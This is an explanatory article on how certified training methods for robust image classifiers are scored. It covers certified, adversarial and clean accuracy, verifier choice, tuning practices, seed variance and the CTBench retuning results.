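# How certified training methods are evaluated: metrics beyond certified accuracy

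## Certified training and the numbers used to score it

Certified training methods train neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a program can afterwards prove that small changes to an input will not change the network's answer. They are needed because networks can misclassify images that someone has altered very slightly, known as adversarial examples. Many defences against these images failed once somebody built a better attack. A proof covers every permitted change, including changes that no attack has tried.

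Researchers usually rank these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images for which such a proof succeeds. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) call it the main metric for certified training in *CTBENCH*, a software library and benchmark that retrains the leading methods under common conditions. Certified accuracy depends not only on the network but also on the program that searches for proofs and how long that program may run. It is also hard to interpret without two other accuracies.

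### The perturbation radius

A proof needs an exact statement of which changes count as small. Most work on certified training uses the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each input value change independently by at most ε, the perturbation radius. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets every value shift by up to two steps in either direction. The permitted images form a box around the original, with one dimension per input value. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the box has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, because each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. Even if only whole steps count, each value has five options, so the box holds about 5^3072 images, far too many to check one by one.

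The usual test radii are 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 1/255 on TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and 0.1 and 0.3 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A larger radius makes the box larger and the requirement harder to meet, so accuracies under perturbation are comparable only at the same radius on the same dataset.

### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

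The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point in the box and computes which way to move each input value to raise the network's loss, the error score that training reduces. It takes a step in that direction, moves the point back into the box if it has left, and repeats. If PGD ends on an image that the network misclassifies, this proves the network is vulnerable there, but a failed attack doesn't prove it is robust, because the loss can have many separate peaks within the box and PGD may climb the wrong one.

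Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of a PGD attack missing an image that a small network misclassified. They ran 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starting points at radius 0.1 around a handwritten eight, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same region then found an image that the network classified as a two.

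PGD training, the best-known form of adversarial training, builds this attack into the training loop: at each step it finds perturbed images with PGD and adjusts the network to classify those correctly. Write L* for the worst-case loss, the highest loss anywhere in the box. The loss at the point that PGD finds, L_adv, can equal L* but never exceed it. PGD training therefore pushes down a lower bound, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, point out that this does not guarantee a small L*. Certified training in its original form works from the other side. It computes a loss L_ver that L* cannot exceed, and minimises that. In the notation of De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, the relation is

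L_adv ≤ L* ≤ L_ver.

If L_ver is small, L* must be small too. But L_ver can be far above L*, and training then penalises the network for weaknesses it does not have, which lowers clean accuracy.

The two kinds of training give very different networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the PGD-trained network in CTBench classified 88.67% of unmodified images correctly and withstood attack on 72.41%. Its certified accuracy was about zero. The verifier, the program that searches for proofs, could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a small sample, and the network may well be robust on many of the images where it withstood attack.

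### Three accuracies and their order

Clean accuracy, which many papers call natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a given attack has searched the perturbation radius. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the network predicts the correct class throughout the radius. Adversarial and certified accuracy are both estimates of true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly at every point within the radius. Researchers usually cannot measure true robust accuracy itself on networks of practical size.

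For one network, one test set and one radius, these fall in a fixed order:

certified ≤ true robust ≤ adversarial ≤ clean.

The first inequality holds because a sound verifier never proves anything false, so every image it certifies is truly robust, though it may miss some robust images. The second holds because no attack can succeed on a truly robust image, though an attack may also fail on a vulnerable one. The third requires that the attack be allowed to return the unmodified image. Any image the network already misclassifies then counts as a success for the attack, so only correctly classified images can survive. Otherwise, an attack could start from a misclassified image and return a modified version that the network classifies correctly, and the image would count as surviving the attack without counting toward clean accuracy.

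Take a constructed test of 10,000 images. The network classifies 7,900 correctly, 6,800 of those survive the attack, and the verifier proves 6,400.

| Outcome | Images | True status |
|---|---|---|
| Network is wrong on the original | 2,100 | Not robust |
| Attack finds a misclassified variant | 1,100 | Not robust |
| Attack fails and so does the verifier | 400 | Unknown |
| Verifier finds a proof | 6,400 | Robust |

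Clean accuracy is 79%, adversarial accuracy 68% and certified accuracy 64%, so true robust accuracy lies between 64% and 68%. Each of the 400 undecided images is either vulnerable but missed by the attack or robust but not proven so by the verifier, and the counts don't show which. A stronger attack can only lower the 68% and a better verifier can only raise the 64%, but neither changes the network or its true robust accuracy.

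### How a bound can fail on a robust image

A verifier works with margins, where the margin between the correct class and a rival is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for the rival. The image is robust if every margin stays above zero throughout the box. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that finding the smallest margin exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Practical verifiers therefore start with a lower bound on the smallest margin, which is easier to compute. A positive bound proves that the image is robust.

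Interval bound propagation, or IBP, is the simplest way to bound a network's outputs. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, working from the input to the output. In a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a constant, IBP passes the midpoints of the intervals through the layer like an ordinary input and multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of W. Most of these networks follow each linear layer with ReLU neurons, which compute ReLU(x) = max(0, x), and IBP applies this function to both limits. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

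Computing an interval for each operation in turn sometimes gives the exact output range. Mao, Balauca and Vechev use the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU in [0, 2] and y in [0, 2], which is the true range.

Now take a margin that two separate neurons compute from the same input,

m(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1].

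The two terms cancel, so the margin is 0.5 everywhere and the input is robust. IBP bounds each neuron separately and gets [0, 1] for both. To find the lowest possible margin, it uses 0 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, which gives 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. No value of x produces that combination, but IBP includes it because it doesn't track that the neurons share an input. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with a small two-input network. The rival class's score minus the correct class's score is at most −0.3, so the network is robust, but the interval upper bound is 0.6.

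Linear bounds keep more of the relation between neurons. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines in x, so terms in x can cancel later. In the example, the line x/2 lies below the first ReLU and the line (x + 1)/2 lies above the second, so the margin is at least 0.5 + x/2 − (x + 1)/2 = 0. This bound is better than −0.5 but is still not a proof, because the margin must be above zero.

Splitting the problem at x = 0 shows that the margin is 0.5 everywhere. For x between −1 and 0, both neurons output zero, so the margin is 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, both output x, so the network is linear, the linear bounds are exact, and the margin is 0.5 + x − x = 0.5. This split alone is not enough for IBP, because each neuron still ranges over [0, 1] on the positive half and the interval bound is still −0.5.

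The ReLU's kink at zero causes the difficulty in this example. A ReLU neuron is unstable if its input can be either negative or positive within the perturbation radius. A stable neuron either always outputs zero or always passes its input through unchanged, so linear bounds can represent it exactly. In practice, researchers count a neuron as unstable when the computed lower bound on its input is negative and the upper bound is positive, so the count depends on how the bounds are computed as well as on the network.

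### Verifiers, branch and bound, and timeouts

IBP and linear bounds are incomplete verifiers. They prove that some images are robust but leave other robust images undecided because the bounds are loose. A complete verifier can decide every image, given unlimited time. Most current complete verifiers use branch and bound, which repeatedly applies the procedure of splitting at x = 0. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verification methods were special cases of branch and bound.

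The verifier first bounds the margin over the whole box. If the bound is positive, it has proved robustness and stops. Otherwise, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes, it picks an unstable neuron, makes two subproblems, one where the neuron's input is negative and one where it is not, and computes a new lower bound for each. It drops any subproblem with a positive bound and splits the rest again. Meanwhile, it uses an ordinary attack to look for points in the box with a low margin. These points are useful because, as *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) explains, the margin at any point is an upper limit on the smallest margin, and a point with a negative margin is a counterexample that ends the search.

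With 30 unstable neurons, a complete verifier can face 2^30 combinations, over a billion, although good bounds rule out most of them in bulk. Every evaluation therefore sets a timeout for each image, and an image that the verifier cannot certify within that time counts as not certified. With CTBench's timeout of 1,000 seconds, verifying 10,000 images one after another could take up to about 116 days. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* that a complete method with a timeout is in effect an incomplete one. A published certified accuracy is thus a lower bound even when the verifier is complete in theory.

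Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and the gap between them varies. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver 10 minutes per image, used a faster relaxation when time ran out, and counted any image still undecided as attackable. For one small MNIST network at radius 0.3, the solver timed out on 58 of 10,000 images, so the timeouts could have lowered certified accuracy by at most 0.58 percentage points.

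The choice of verifier can matter much more. For the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues at radius 2/255, interval bounds alone gave a certified accuracy of 44.12%, while the exact solver gave 50.02%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the two figures were nearly equal, at 91.79% and 91.95%. A verifier that is usually tighter can also score lower. Zhang and colleagues checked an IBP-trained MNIST network at radius 0.3 with interval bounds and with CROWN, a linear method that normally gives much tighter bounds. Interval bounds certified 89.32% of the images and CROWN certified 34.74%. Training had fitted the network to interval bounds, which is a good reason to score rival methods with a strong complete verifier and the same timeout.

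### The training methods

Six methods recur in the comparisons, and each has at least one setting that trades off clean accuracy against ease of certification.

IBP training computes the ordinary training loss on the worst combination of output scores that the interval bounds allow (the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for the others). The total loss is κ times the clean loss plus (1 − κ) times this worst-case loss, so κ controls the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues lowered κ from 1 to 1/2 during training while raising the radius from zero.

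**CROWN-IBP**, from Zhang and colleagues, keeps the fast intervals for the hidden layers but computes linear bounds backwards from the output to tighten the bound on the final margins. Here too, κ weighs the clean loss against the worst-case loss. A second setting, β, controls the mix of linear and interval bounds in the final bound.

**SABR**, from Müller and colleagues, runs a PGD attack, then applies IBP to a small box around the point it finds, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the permitted region. The parameter λ sets the width of the small box as a fraction of the permitted region's width. At λ = 1 the method is IBP training, and as λ approaches zero it becomes adversarial training.

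TAPS splits the network into two parts. IBP propagates the input box through the first part, and a PGD attack then searches the resulting box of intermediate values for the worst outputs of the second part. IBP's overestimate and PGD's underestimate partly cancel. The trade-off depends on where the network is split and on w_TAPS, the weight of this loss relative to an ordinary IBP loss.

**STAPS** is TAPS with SABR's small box in place of the full input box. Its settings are the size of the box, from SABR, and the position of the cut and the weight, from TAPS.

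**MTL-IBP**, from De Palma and colleagues, adds the adversarial loss and the IBP loss with fixed weights:

L = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP.

The setting α runs from 0, which is adversarial training, to 1, which is IBP training. On CIFAR-10, the best balance was at an α of around 0.5 for radius 8/255 and between 0.001 and 0.01 for radius 2/255.

The last four methods train on losses that can fall below L*, so a low training loss does not by itself guarantee robustness. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the current leading methods generally as unsound approximations of this kind. This does not weaken the certificates, because a verifier proves them by examining the finished network.

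A configuration is one complete choice of a method's settings, and different configurations of the same method can produce very different networks. Müller and colleagues varied λ from 1 down to 0.0125 on CIFAR-10. Clean and adversarial accuracy rose as the box shrank. Certified accuracy fell quickly under interval bounds, but under MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, it rose at first and dropped only later, so the best λ depends on the verifier used for scoring. In the TAPS experiments on MNIST at radius 0.3, the network trained with w_TAPS at 5 reached 97.94% clean, 94.01% adversarial and 93.62% certified accuracy. With w_TAPS at 20, clean accuracy rose slightly to 98.75% and adversarial accuracy to 94.33%, but certified accuracy fell to 82.67%. Certification at that setting was slow enough that the team scored only part of the test set.

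## How one certified accuracy figure ranked the methods from 2018 to 2024

Between 2018 and 2024, researchers who proposed a certified training method usually published a table of each method's clean and certified accuracy at each radius, aiming to beat earlier results. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Gowal and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 50.02% for IBP in 2018, and CROWN-IBP reached 53.97% a year later. COLT, which attacks the values inside the network as well as the input, reached 60.5% in 2020, and SABR reached 62.84% in 2022. Later gains were very small. STAPS added 0.14 points in 2023, and MTL-IBP scored 0.26 points higher than STAPS.

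The table below gives the results, in per cent, for the six main methods as their developers first published them. The IBP row is the 2021 version by Shi and colleagues, who added a special initialisation and regularisation and cut the training time. The CROWN-IBP row combines results from two papers because the figures at 8/255 come from a less computationally demanding version that Xu and colleagues published in 2020.

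| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 | 52.85 | 48.94 | 34.97 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 | 53.97 | 46.29 | 33.38 |
| SABR | 79.24 | 62.84 | 52.38 | 35.13 |
| TAPS | 75.09 | 61.56 | 49.76 | 35.10 |
| STAPS | 79.76 | 62.98 | 52.82 | 34.65 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 63.24 | 53.35 | 35.44 |

The six methods rank in the same order by clean and certified accuracy at 2/255, but not at 8/255. At 8/255, certified accuracy spans only 2.06 points, while clean accuracy spans 7.06. STAPS ranks fifth by certified accuracy, 0.32 points behind the older IBP, but second by clean accuracy, almost four points ahead of IBP.

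These six also leave out other methods, such as SortNet, a network architecture with robustness built into its design. SortNet's published results at 8/255 were 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy, better than every row above on both measures. At 2/255 it was well behind, with 56.94% certified accuracy. Müller and colleagues compared SABR with SortNet in a separate table and noted that such a network can be robust against only one type of perturbation at a time.

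### Where the figures came from

Each pair of accuracies in the table belongs to one configuration, and researchers chose a new configuration for each radius. A method's good results at both radii therefore come from two quite different training losses. For SABR, Müller and colleagues set the small box to 0.1 of the full width at 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255. They also multiplied the interval bounds of unstable neurons by 0.8 during training, but only at 2/255. For MTL-IBP, De Palma and colleagues used an α of 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

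Researchers rarely retrained their rivals' methods, because training and verification are expensive. They quoted earlier papers instead. Both Müller and colleagues and De Palma and colleagues took the best published result for each rival on any architecture, which is generous to the rival but mixes networks of different sizes. In De Palma and colleagues' table, IBP has a certified accuracy of 56.18% at 2/255 and SABR has 63.28%, both from networks twice as wide as the one they trained themselves. Against that SABR figure, MTL-IBP's 63.24% is no longer ahead. It is behind by 0.04 points, or four images in 10,000. (CC-IBP, a closely related loss from the same paper, was still ahead with 63.78%.)

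The verifiers differed too. The original certified accuracies for IBP and CROWN-IBP came from fast interval bounds, whereas SABR's came from MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. De Palma and colleagues used a different branch-and-bound program with a timeout of 1,800 seconds per image, though it could stop earlier on images it was unlikely to finish.

Müller and colleagues measured how much the choice of verifier mattered by running MN-BaB on networks that earlier teams had released. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy rose from 53.97% to 58.19%. The SABR network had 62.57% in the same test, so its published lead of almost nine points shrank to 4.4. The comparison is imperfect because the released CROWN-IBP network did not quite match its reported performance, but it suggests that about half of SABR's apparent advantage came from the verifier. At 8/255, IBP rose to 35.30%, which put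 it ahead of the SABR network at 35.25% and reversed their ranking.

The figures also depend on chance. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so the same method with the same settings gives a slightly different network each time. The 34.97% for IBP at 8/255 looks like one of the better runs. IBP's developers trained this network five times and found an average certified accuracy of 34.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. De Palma and colleagues repeated their training three more times, but on only one benchmark, so most of their results have no measure of spread.

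Researchers normally tune settings on a validation set and use the test set once, at the end. De Palma and colleagues state that they tuned "directly" on the evaluation sets for their main table. They did this to make the comparison fair, since it seemed to be standard practice, and they cite the IBP, CROWN-IBP and SABR papers as examples. The practice tends to inflate results, because each configuration's score on a test set is partly luck, and the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. The inflation grows with the number of configurations tried, so it may differ across methods.

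### What the researchers were tuning for

Tuning needs an objective, and researchers had not agreed on one. A team that cares only about certified accuracy will accept a large loss of clean accuracy for a small gain in certified accuracy, but a team that maximizes the sum of the two will not. Kaulen and colleagues found that most earlier papers did not disclose an objective or a tuning procedure, including the papers behind IBP's 2021 version, CROWN-IBP, SABR and TAPS.

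They name two exceptions, Mao and colleagues, who tuned for certified accuracy only in CTBench, and De Palma and colleagues, whom they describe as tuning for the sum of clean and certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues' paper on MTL-IBP is less definite. For the main results, it describes a manual search over α and the strength of one regularisation term, first to find the right order of magnitude and then to refine the value. An explicit sum appears in a separate study, for which the team held out the last 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They defined the best network as the one with the smallest sum of the ordinary loss on clean images and an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which they computed with branch and bound on 100 images. Losses and accuracies usually move together, but they can rank networks differently because a loss also depends on how confident the network is.

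Which method ranks higher can depend on the objective. In the published figures at 8/255, IBP beats STAPS on certified accuracy, 34.97 to 34.65, but STAPS wins on the sum of clean and certified accuracy, 87.47 to 83.91. The sum gives clean and certified accuracy equal weight, though a hospital that expects no attackers and an operator that expects many would presumably weigh them differently. When a paper gives one configuration and no objective, the reader can't tell whether low clean accuracy is a limit of the method or a tradeoff the team chose.

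### The case for a single figure

Nevertheless, the field had good reasons to settle on certified accuracy. No later attack can invalidate it, whereas adversarial accuracy can fall whenever someone finds a stronger attack.

Certified accuracy also gives researchers better incentives than adversarial accuracy does. A researcher can raise a network's adversarial accuracy by attacking it weakly, whether on purpose or through a bug. A weak verifier only lowers certified accuracy, so researchers who want a higher number must train a better network or find valid proofs for more inputs.

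Certified accuracy also has the same meaning in all papers that use the same radius and test set. It is a guaranteed minimum for robust accuracy. It partly reflects clean accuracy too, because a misclassified image doesn't count as certified, even if the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the box.

Certified accuracy can prove that one network is more robust than another if it exceeds the other network's accuracy under attack. In Müller and colleagues' re-check at 2/255, the CROWN-IBP network withstood attack on 59.58% of the images, so its true robust accuracy is at most 59.58%. The SABR network had a certified accuracy of 62.57%, which is a lower bound on its true robust accuracy. SABR's network is therefore more robust on this test set by at least 2.99 points.

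### When two methods differ by a few tenths

The same reasoning cannot determine whether the IBP or the SABR network is more robust at 8/255, because the ranges for their true robust accuracy overlap. The range is 35.30% to 35.43% for IBP and 35.25% to 35.70% for SABR. Their clean accuracies differ much more, at 48.94% for IBP and 52.00% for SABR. A user would therefore have good reason to choose the SABR network, although its certified accuracy is slightly lower.

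Even if a verifier could decide every image, a lead of a few tenths of a point would be weak evidence that one training method is better than another. At 2/255, MTL-IBP leads STAPS by 0.26 points, or 26 images in 10,000. Suppose the verifier certifies 500 images only for the MTL-IBP network and 474 only for the STAPS network. If we treat the test set as a random sample, the standard error of the difference is about √(500 + 474) ≈ 31 images. The lead is smaller than that, so another test set of the same size could easily reverse it.

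That calculation covers only the choice of test images. Retraining adds more variation. For IBP at 8/255, the standard deviation between runs was about as large as MTL-IBP's 0.31-point lead over SABR at that radius. Changing the verifier moved IBP's figure by 0.33 points. The paper on SABR also gives two results for SABR at 2/255, 62.84% in the main table and 62.57% in the re-check, with slightly different clean accuracies. The gap between them is larger than the gap between MTL-IBP and STAPS. The jump from about 54% to more than 60% is much too large to be noise of this kind, but these figures don't establish the order of SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP.

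### The trade-off curves in the original papers

Some papers did print more than one configuration. Müller and colleagues plotted certified against clean accuracy with one point per method, and Mao and colleagues made a similar plot for TAPS on a small network. Müller and colleagues also showed how SABR's accuracies changed with the size of the small box, using three verifiers.

De Palma and colleagues drew such curves for MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and a third loss, Exp-IBP, which combines the logarithms of the adversarial and IBP losses. As α rose, clean accuracy fell steadily, but certified accuracy under branch and bound sometimes rose before falling. Exp-IBP was extremely sensitive to α at 2/255, where its best results all came with α near 0.1. They concluded that users should tune α to the trade-off they want and the time they have for verification. That advice is hard to reconcile with ranking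 methods by one configuration each.

These curves could not replace the main tables. They plotted each accuracy against a method's own setting, and λ in SABR has no direct equivalent in MTL-IBP. The two teams also left out the older baselines. Readers therefore could not compare the methods' certified accuracy at the same clean accuracy. Both teams used only the first 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for an accuracy near 60%.

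De Palma and colleagues' own TinyImageNet experiments provided a stronger test of the single-row comparison. Their main table showed MTL-IBP 3.93 points above STAPS, the best earlier method, in certified accuracy, and 8.58 points above it in clean accuracy. SABR's quoted result was lower still. But when the team tuned SABR themselves, it performed about as well as their new losses and far better than its published figures. Much of the apparent advance over SABR therefore came from tuning. De Palma and colleagues similarly concluded that the exact formula for the loss mattered less than having a setting that moves it smoothly between adversarial and IBP training.

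### An early leaderboard

*SoK* (2020), by Li, Xie and Li, surveyed certified robustness and tried to bring the scattered results together in a benchmark and leaderboard. Later papers cite its 2023 version. It covered both certification and training methods, including those that add random noise and give guarantees that hold only with high probability. For training, it again reported the best certified accuracy at each radius. CTBench, by Mao and colleagues, reports that the highest values in the *SoK* benchmark were 89% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

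Mao and colleagues call the benchmark outdated because newer methods had passed 93% on MNIST and 62% on CIFAR-10, but age cannot fully explain its lower figures. Gowal and colleagues had reported 91.95% on MNIST in 2018, and COLT had reached 60.5% on CIFAR-10 in 2020. Both results were higher than the benchmark's and predated its 2023 version, though they probably used different networks or verifiers. SABR's 62.84% on CIFAR-10 was also public by October 2022, so anyone who compared a new method with the leaderboard's 51% would have overstated its gain by almost 12 points.

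## CTBench: the same methods retuned under one protocol

Leaderboards collect figures that different teams produced under different conditions. For CTBench, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Mao and colleagues instead retrained networks with IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP in one codebase and certified them all with one verifier. To show what a network can achieve when its robustness doesn't have to be proved, they also trained two adversarial baselines, PGD training and the newer EDAC, which uses an extra gradient step.

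### One network, one verifier and a search for each method

Every method trains the same seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, which has over 10 million parameters. CTBench uses five settings: MNIST at 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet at 1/255. For verification, CTBench first applies interval bounds and CROWN-IBP bounds, then runs MN-BaB, the branch-and-bound program, for up to 1,000 seconds on each image that remains undecided.

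All methods also share one form of training loss:

L = (1 − w) · L_clean + w · L_robust + L_reg.

L_robust is the method's own loss and w is its weight. L_reg contains a term that stabilises early training and an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the network's weights. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted, so they searched for a penalty that made training and validation performance roughly similar.

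The search covered six strengths of the L1 penalty and four values of w, from 0.7 to 1. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it added a seventh penalty strength and tried three training radii, since training at a larger radius than the test radius can help. These options give 7 × 4 × 3 = 84 combinations for IBP. The search also covered settings specific to each method, such as three values of α for MTL-IBP, which bring its total to 252. The team narrowed the search by judgement where it could, and Kaulen and colleagues put its size at up to 250 evaluations.

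Retuning the methods under one protocol is much more systematic than quoting old papers. However, Kaulen and colleagues list CTBench among the papers that tuned on the test set, so its scores are probably somewhat inflated too. The search was also narrow in places. For SABR and STAPS, CTBench mostly kept the published size of the small box and otherwise tried only larger ones.

The narrow search probably matters on TinyImageNet, where De Palma and colleagues had already tuned SABR to be competitive. CTBench's SABR network has a certified accuracy of only 20.96%, compared with 27.73% for MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues later found a SABR configuration with 28.86%, so the large gap in CTBench is weak evidence of how well SABR can perform.

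### Two faults in batch normalisation

CNN7 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using their mean and spread over a batch, the group of images used for each update. Mao and colleagues found two faults in how earlier code did this.

When a batch is too large for the computer's memory, the program splits it into parts and adds up their gradients before updating the network. Earlier code normalised each part with that part's own statistics, so the update differed from a full-batch update. CTBench computes the statistics over the whole batch.

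The second fault was that the statistics changed within a single update. Earlier code typically used averages accumulated over past batches for the PGD attack and the robust loss, but statistics from the current batch for the clean loss. The two losses were therefore computed on slightly different networks, and mixing them did not work properly. CTBench uses the current batch for everything, which makes values of w between 0 and 1 usable. The search selected such values for SABR and MTL-IBP at CIFAR-10 2/255, and CTBench reports that these values can improve clean and certified accuracy by a large margin at small radii.

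### Published and retuned results

The first table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with the published figure before the arrow and Mao and colleagues' figure after it.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 97.95 → 98.26 | 93.10 → 93.80 | 52.85 → 55.99 | 34.97 → 35.28 | 17.87 → 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.76 → 98.21 | 92.98 → 93.90 | 53.97 → 57.11 | 33.38 → 32.59 | 17.93 → 22.14 |
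| SABR | 98.22 → 98.40 | 93.40 → 93.68 | 62.84 → 63.61 | 35.13 → 35.34 | 20.46 → 20.96 |
| TAPS | 98.39 → 98.52 | 93.62 → 93.95 | 61.56 → 61.27 | 35.10 → 35.25 | 20.82 → 21.58 |
| STAPS | 98.37 → 98.47 | 93.51 → 93.64 | 62.98 → 64.21 | 34.65 → 35.11 | 22.16 → 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.38 → 98.37 | 93.62 → 93.90 | 63.24 → 64.41 | 35.44 → 35.41 | 26.09 → 27.73 |

The second gives clean accuracy for the same networks.

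| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.84 → 98.87 | 97.67 → 98.54 | 66.84 → 67.49 | 48.94 → 48.51 | 25.92 → 26.77 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.83 → 98.94 | 98.18 → 98.48 | 71.52 → 67.60 | 46.29 → 48.25 | 25.62 → 28.44 |
| SABR | 99.23 → 99.08 | 98.75 → 98.66 | 79.24 → 77.86 | 52.38 → 52.71 | 28.85 → 30.58 |
| TAPS | 99.19 → 99.16 | 97.94 → 98.56 | 75.09 → 74.44 | 49.76 → 49.96 | 28.34 → 28.64 |
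| STAPS | 99.15 → 99.11 | 98.53 → 98.74 | 79.76 → 77.05 | 52.82 → 51.49 | 28.98 → 30.63 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.25 → 99.18 | 98.80 → 98.74 | 80.11 → 78.82 | 53.35 → 54.28 | 37.56 → 35.97 |

Certified accuracy rose in 26 of the 30 cases. Clean accuracy rose in only 16, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it fell for every method except IBP, with CROWN-IBP losing almost four points.

The two oldest methods gained the most certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP gained 4.21 points and overtook SABR and TAPS. In a summary for lay readers, Mao and colleagues write that many older techniques perform much better than earlier papers reported, which narrows the lead of the newer ones. MTL-IBP kept most of its lead over IBP at CIFAR-10 2/255, where it shrank from 10.39 points to 8.42, and on TinyImageNet, where it shrank from 8.22 to 7.91. At CIFAR-10 8/255, the lead shrank from 0.47 points to 0.13.

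The cause of the higher figures is harder to identify. On their conference poster, Mao and colleagues describe gains comparable to algorithmic advances "with only implementation changes". In their one worked example, IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the gain appears to come mostly from tuning. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%, the same settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and further tuning raised this to 93.80%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, more than half of IBP's 3.14-point gain came from adding stronger verification. The published 52.85% came from interval bounds, which alone certify 54.22% of images on the retuned network.

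A test on a smaller five-layer network suggests that the code has a larger effect. With settings tuned for CNN7, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 92.88% in CTBench's code and 81.81% in De Palma and colleagues' code. For MTL-IBP, the difference was about one point. An 11-point effect from code is hard to reconcile with the 0.08 points on CNN7, unless the older code needed quite different settings on the smaller network. Mao and colleagues say that the effects of code and tuning cannot be fully separated, because the corrected code permits settings that the old code did not.

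### The gap on MNIST at radius 0.3

Mao and colleagues illustrate the shrinking lead with certified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. In the published figures, IBP had a certified error of 6.90% on MNIST at 0.3. The best newer methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, both had 6.38%. The paper computes

(100 − 93.10) / (100 − 93.62) − 1 = 6.90 / 6.38 − 1 ≈ 8.15%.

After retuning, IBP has an error of 6.20% and TAPS, now the best, has 6.05%:

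(100 − 93.80) / (100 − 93.95) − 1 = 6.20 / 6.05 − 1 ≈ 2.48%.

The paper calls both results a relative reduction in certified error, but its formula divides by the newer method's error, so it gives the percentage by which IBP's error is larger. Dividing by IBP's error gives the actual reductions, which are about 7.54% (0.52 / 6.90) before retuning and 2.42% (0.15 / 6.20) after. The slip barely affects the conclusion, because the newer methods' lead over IBP still fell from 52 to 15 images in a test set of 10,000.

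### The remaining gaps and the variation between seeds

The main results come from one fixed random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. Mao and colleagues also trained each method with three seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of certified accuracy for four of the five settings.

| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
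|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 93.82 ± 0.10 | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 34.99 ± 0.28 | 19.87 ± 0.19 |
| CROWN-IBP | 93.84 ± 0.12 | 56.69 ± 0.58 | 32.49 ± 0.18 | 21.69 ± 0.42 |
| SABR | 93.64 ± 0.06 | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 34.97 ± 0.62 | 21.14 ± 0.20 |
| TAPS | 93.90 ± 0.11 | 61.37 ± 0.09 | 34.89 ± 0.40 | 21.54 ± 0.22 |
| STAPS | 93.60 ± 0.05 | 63.96 ± 0.27 | 35.32 ± 0.25 | 22.03 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 93.82 ± 0.21 | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 35.23 ± 0.18 | 27.49 ± 0.21 |

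On MNIST at 0.3, even the 15-image lead mostly disappears. TAPS leads IBP by 0.08 points, less than the standard deviation of either, and MTL-IBP has the same mean as IBP. IBP leads SABR and STAPS by about 0.2 points.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, STAPS ranks fifth of six in the main results, which come from a single run, but first when runs are averaged. CROWN-IBP is clearly behind. The other five methods are within 0.43 points of each other, and SABR's standard deviation is 0.62, so they are too close to rank by certified accuracy from these runs.

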